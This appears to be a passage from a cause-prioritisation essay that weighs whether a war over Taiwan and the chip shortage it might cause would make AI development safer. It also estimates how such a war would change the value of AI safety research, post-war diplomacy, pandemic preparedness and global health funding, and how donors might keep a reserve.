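AI safety research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to detect when they don't. Two more years of it sounds valuable. Forethought gives reasons to prefer a later date: governments would have longer to prepare, more researchers could join the field, and researchers would learn more about how to control AI.

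Some of that reasoning doesn't apply to a war. Forethought expects that if AI takes over AI research late, progress will be slower afterwards, partly because a late date would suggest that AI is hard to improve. If a blockade caused the delay by cutting off chips, the late date wouldn't be evidence of that.

#### What extra time has to achieve

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. In this analysis, running existing models adds risk every month, while training a stronger model adds risk that depends on how much stronger it is. Slowing down leaves the risk from training unchanged and adds more months of risk from running existing models, so extra time helps only if people use it to learn how to make AI safer.

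In Gan's scenario, a company developing AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. Under favourable conditions, the chance falls to about 8 per cent if the company first spends up to a year on safety research and then follows its original development path. The 75 per cent is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the comparison matters more than the exact numbers.

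The strategy works so well partly because computing power quadruples every year in its scenario. A company that starts a year late can repeat its planned research with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In a war over Taiwan, the stock of chips would hardly grow, so waiting would free almost no chips for safety. No one would have told the company to put safety first either, and its managers might respond to the shortage by cutting safety research to protect the next model.

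*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) draws a similar contrast between racing and an agreed pause:

| | Development takes 18 months at full speed | Development takes 36 months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides race | 80% chance of catastrophe | 87% |
| Both sides keep to a 24-month pause | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both sides keep to a 36-month pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |

Doubling the development time slightly raises the danger if the race continues. Although the second column doesn't simulate a chip shortage, it gives a reason not to assume that slower development is necessarily safer. Nearly all of the benefit comes from two sides agreeing to stop, which is very unlikely when they are at war.

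#### What a war would take away

Safety researchers also need chips, because they have to train and test models to find out whether their methods work. If Washington pooled the country's chips in one company, researchers at its rivals and at universities could lose access to most of the chips they use now. The chosen company might have more chips than before, but its military customers would probably get them first.

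The loss of contact between the United States and China could do more harm. The Council on Foreign Relations reported in September 2026 that the two governments were expected to hold their first official dialogue on AI, after agreeing in May that safety measures were important. A war over Taiwan would probably end that dialogue. 80,000 Hours notes that China withdrew from climate negotiations with the United States in 2022 in protest at American diplomacy in Taiwan.

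Companies would probably publish less too. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that once leaders treat AI as a matter of national security, they might attack each other's data centres and run secret programmes that leave little room for safety research. It adds that severe mutual sabotage could itself delay AI significantly. There would be even less trust and openness during such a delay.

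A country also needs a lead before it can safely slow down. In one of AI 2027's two endings, the leading American company uses its lead to pause and fix its models. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* concludes that an invasion could make this impossible by letting China catch up. That conclusion depends heavily on the post's doubtful figure for how fast Chinese compute will grow. If the United States kept its compute advantage, it might have more time for caution, though its leaders might prefer to use the advantage to try to win the war.

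#### When the chips come back

If developers kept improving their algorithms during a shortage, progress could jump once the chips returned. People have the same worry about a moratorium on AI development. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* mentions that computing power could accumulate during a moratorium and that many developers could end up just below the limit, ready to race when it lifted.

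Chips would not pile up in the same way during a conflict over Taiwan, because the fabs would have stopped making them. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year before the shortage. During the shortage it grows threefold a year, all from better algorithms. If intact fabs reopened after three years and immediately returned to pre-war output, the stock of chips would grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, compared with 2.5-fold a year before the war.

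The stock would grow faster than it used to only if output exceeded one and a half times its pre-war level. That could happen if Taiwan's fabs reopened just as the replacements in Arizona and South Korea reached full production. Otherwise, the jump would be a return to the old speed. That could still surprise people, since a regulator who had watched slow progress for three years might have stopped preparing for anything faster.

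#### Weighing the two sides

The timing of a war-caused delay also counts against it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people already alive and finds that moving quickly is often best for them, even at a high risk of catastrophe. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* sums up the preferred strategy as "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth", which means hurrying towards advanced AI, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. A war that began tomorrow would instead cause a delay at the start, when researchers had only weaker models to study. Mindplex also lists militarisation and geopolitical competition among the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire, and a war would bring both.

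Some people think the present AI race is so dangerous that almost any delay would help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a five-year pause might reduce risk substantially, though it might not be enough. Under that proposal governments would enforce limits everywhere, whereas a war over Taiwan would impose no limits on algorithms and would probably not last as long.

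A short blockade that damaged nothing and left both governments willing to talk might make AI slightly safer, but it would cause little delay. An invasion would be much more likely to delay AI by years, but also much more likely to turn it into a secret military project, which would make the extra time less likely to improve safety. A long delay caused by war would therefore more likely than not fail to make AI much safer, and it could easily make AI more dangerous.

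Safety work could still be valuable in such a world, because a rushed military programme might have simple faults that a few good researchers could fix if they were given access. A reasonable range for its value per dollar is half to twice what it is now.

### Why nobody should want the war

Someone who disagrees and thinks that delay would make AI much safer still has to weigh that benefit against the harm of the war. On the corrected figures from McGuire and Ottinger, an invasion raises the chance of a catastrophe by about 3.1 percentage points. If 18 per cent of conflicts delay AI by years, the delay would have to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 17 points to offset that increase. If every invasion halted production, the delay would still have to lower the chance by about 10 points.

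People who put the risk from AI at 75 per cent might think a war could reduce it by 10 points. That estimate would still leave out the soldiers and civilians who would certainly die, the families impoverished in countries that had no part in the war, and the freedom of Taiwan's 23 million people. An agreed pause could provide the same delay without these harms and with a much better chance that researchers would use it well. An agreement is therefore a better goal for anyone who wants more time for safety, and a war would make one harder to reach.

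*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* argues that ordinary standards of evidence should apply to anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers. Ord is objecting to companies racing to build superintelligence, but the principle applies equally to welcoming a war because it might slow those companies down.

### Diplomacy, pandemics and global health

After a war, there would be more diplomatic work to do and fewer people able to do it. The two sides would need to exchange prisoners, reopen shipping and limit the growth of their nuclear forces. This work could possibly become two to five times as valuable as diplomacy is now if done by groups that already had contacts on both sides, but the increase would be much smaller for a group starting from nothing. Diplomacy before a war is counted under prevention.

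Pandemic preparedness becomes more valuable if the conflict delays advanced AI. If a stockpile of protective masks lasts ten years but advanced AI would have made it unnecessary after five, a two-year delay extends its useful life to seven years and makes it 1.4 times as valuable. If hostility between the great powers also doubled the yearly risk of a severe pandemic, perhaps by restarting secret weapons programmes, the stockpile would be worth 2.8 times its original value. Forethought also warns that early AI could make engineered pandemics more likely during these years, before better AI provides the defences.

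Delaying transformative AI would add little to the value of most global health work. A bed net protects a child from malaria for about three years, so nearly all of its benefit comes before transformative AI with or without the delay. Research on new vaccines would gain more from the delay, because AI might otherwise have overtaken it. If the war made poor families poorer and led other donors to cut their aid, each remaining dollar would do somewhat more good.

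With a 3.6 per cent chance of a delayed world, these rough multipliers give:

| Work | Value per dollar in the delayed world | Change in its value today |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 0.5–2 times | −2% to +4% |
| Diplomacy after the war | 2–5 times | +4% to +14% |
| Pandemic preparedness | 1.4–2.8 times | +1% to +6% |
| Global health | 1–1.5 times | 0 to +2% |

These changes are smaller than the errors in any comparison between causes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a fund that scores opportunities in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk on a single scale. *Cross-Cause Fund* reports a first round of more than $700,000. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides money among catastrophic risks than in the rest of its allocation, because that division depends on very uncertain guesses about how dangerous each risk is. If those guesses could be wrong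 by a factor of two, a 3 per cent adjustment for Taiwan makes no practical difference.

The scenario is more useful for choosing between projects within a cause than for dividing money between causes. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* criticises the habit of dividing money among causes first and picking projects afterwards. A donor to pandemic preparedness who takes the risk of a Taiwan conflict seriously might choose masks that last ten years over ones that last three, or a supplier in Brazil over one in China, without changing the pandemic budget.

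### Spend now or keep a reserve

A donor could also wait. Soon after a conflict began, it would be clear whether the fabs had stopped and whether transformative AI was still years away. The donor could then fund the needs of a world where AI is delayed, with no risk of having prepared for a delay that never happens. A vaccine programme could start after the conflict and lose only the years of work it would have done before it.

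If the donor keeps the money in shares and a conflict cuts their value by 40 per cent, each dollar in reserve becomes 60 cents. In the delayed world, that money does five times as much good per dollar as ordinary work today, so the 60 cents are worth 3 dollars of ordinary work. Multiplying by the 3.6 per cent probability of that world gives about 0.11 dollars. In every other world, the donor eventually spends the dollar on ordinary work. The reserve therefore beats spending on ordinary work today only if waiting reduces the dollar's value in those other worlds by less than about 7.5 per cent.

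Whether waiting does that much harm depends on the cause. Ord points out that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours spending soon. Forethought argues that people who can do useful safety work immediately should focus on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early, while funders may do more good by focusing on later arrival, because large sums take years to spend well. It also notes that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, so resources invested in that growth could multiply, but these reasons for waiting have little to do with Taiwan.

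Prevention needs funding now, as does anything that takes years to build, such as trust between Chinese and American scientists. A sensible division is to pay for people, contacts and plans now, and to hold some money back for things that would be bought only after a conflict. Because a delay is so unlikely, a reserve of a few per cent of a large foundation's assets would be plenty.

The reserve should be in assets that would keep their value in a conflict over Taiwan. Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich if AI arrives soon, because the community has invested in leading AI companies. Shares in those companies might crash in such a conflict, just when the community needed the money. Short-term government bonds would earn less in good years but would be a better reserve.

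Donors should also decide in advance what would release the money. Three months without shipments from TSMC's packaging lines would be a better trigger than a declaration of war, because a one-week war might leave chip production intact and a long quarantine might stop it without any declaration. Food and medicine for poor countries need a separate, earlier trigger, since families there could go hungry long before anyone knew how much AI had slowed.
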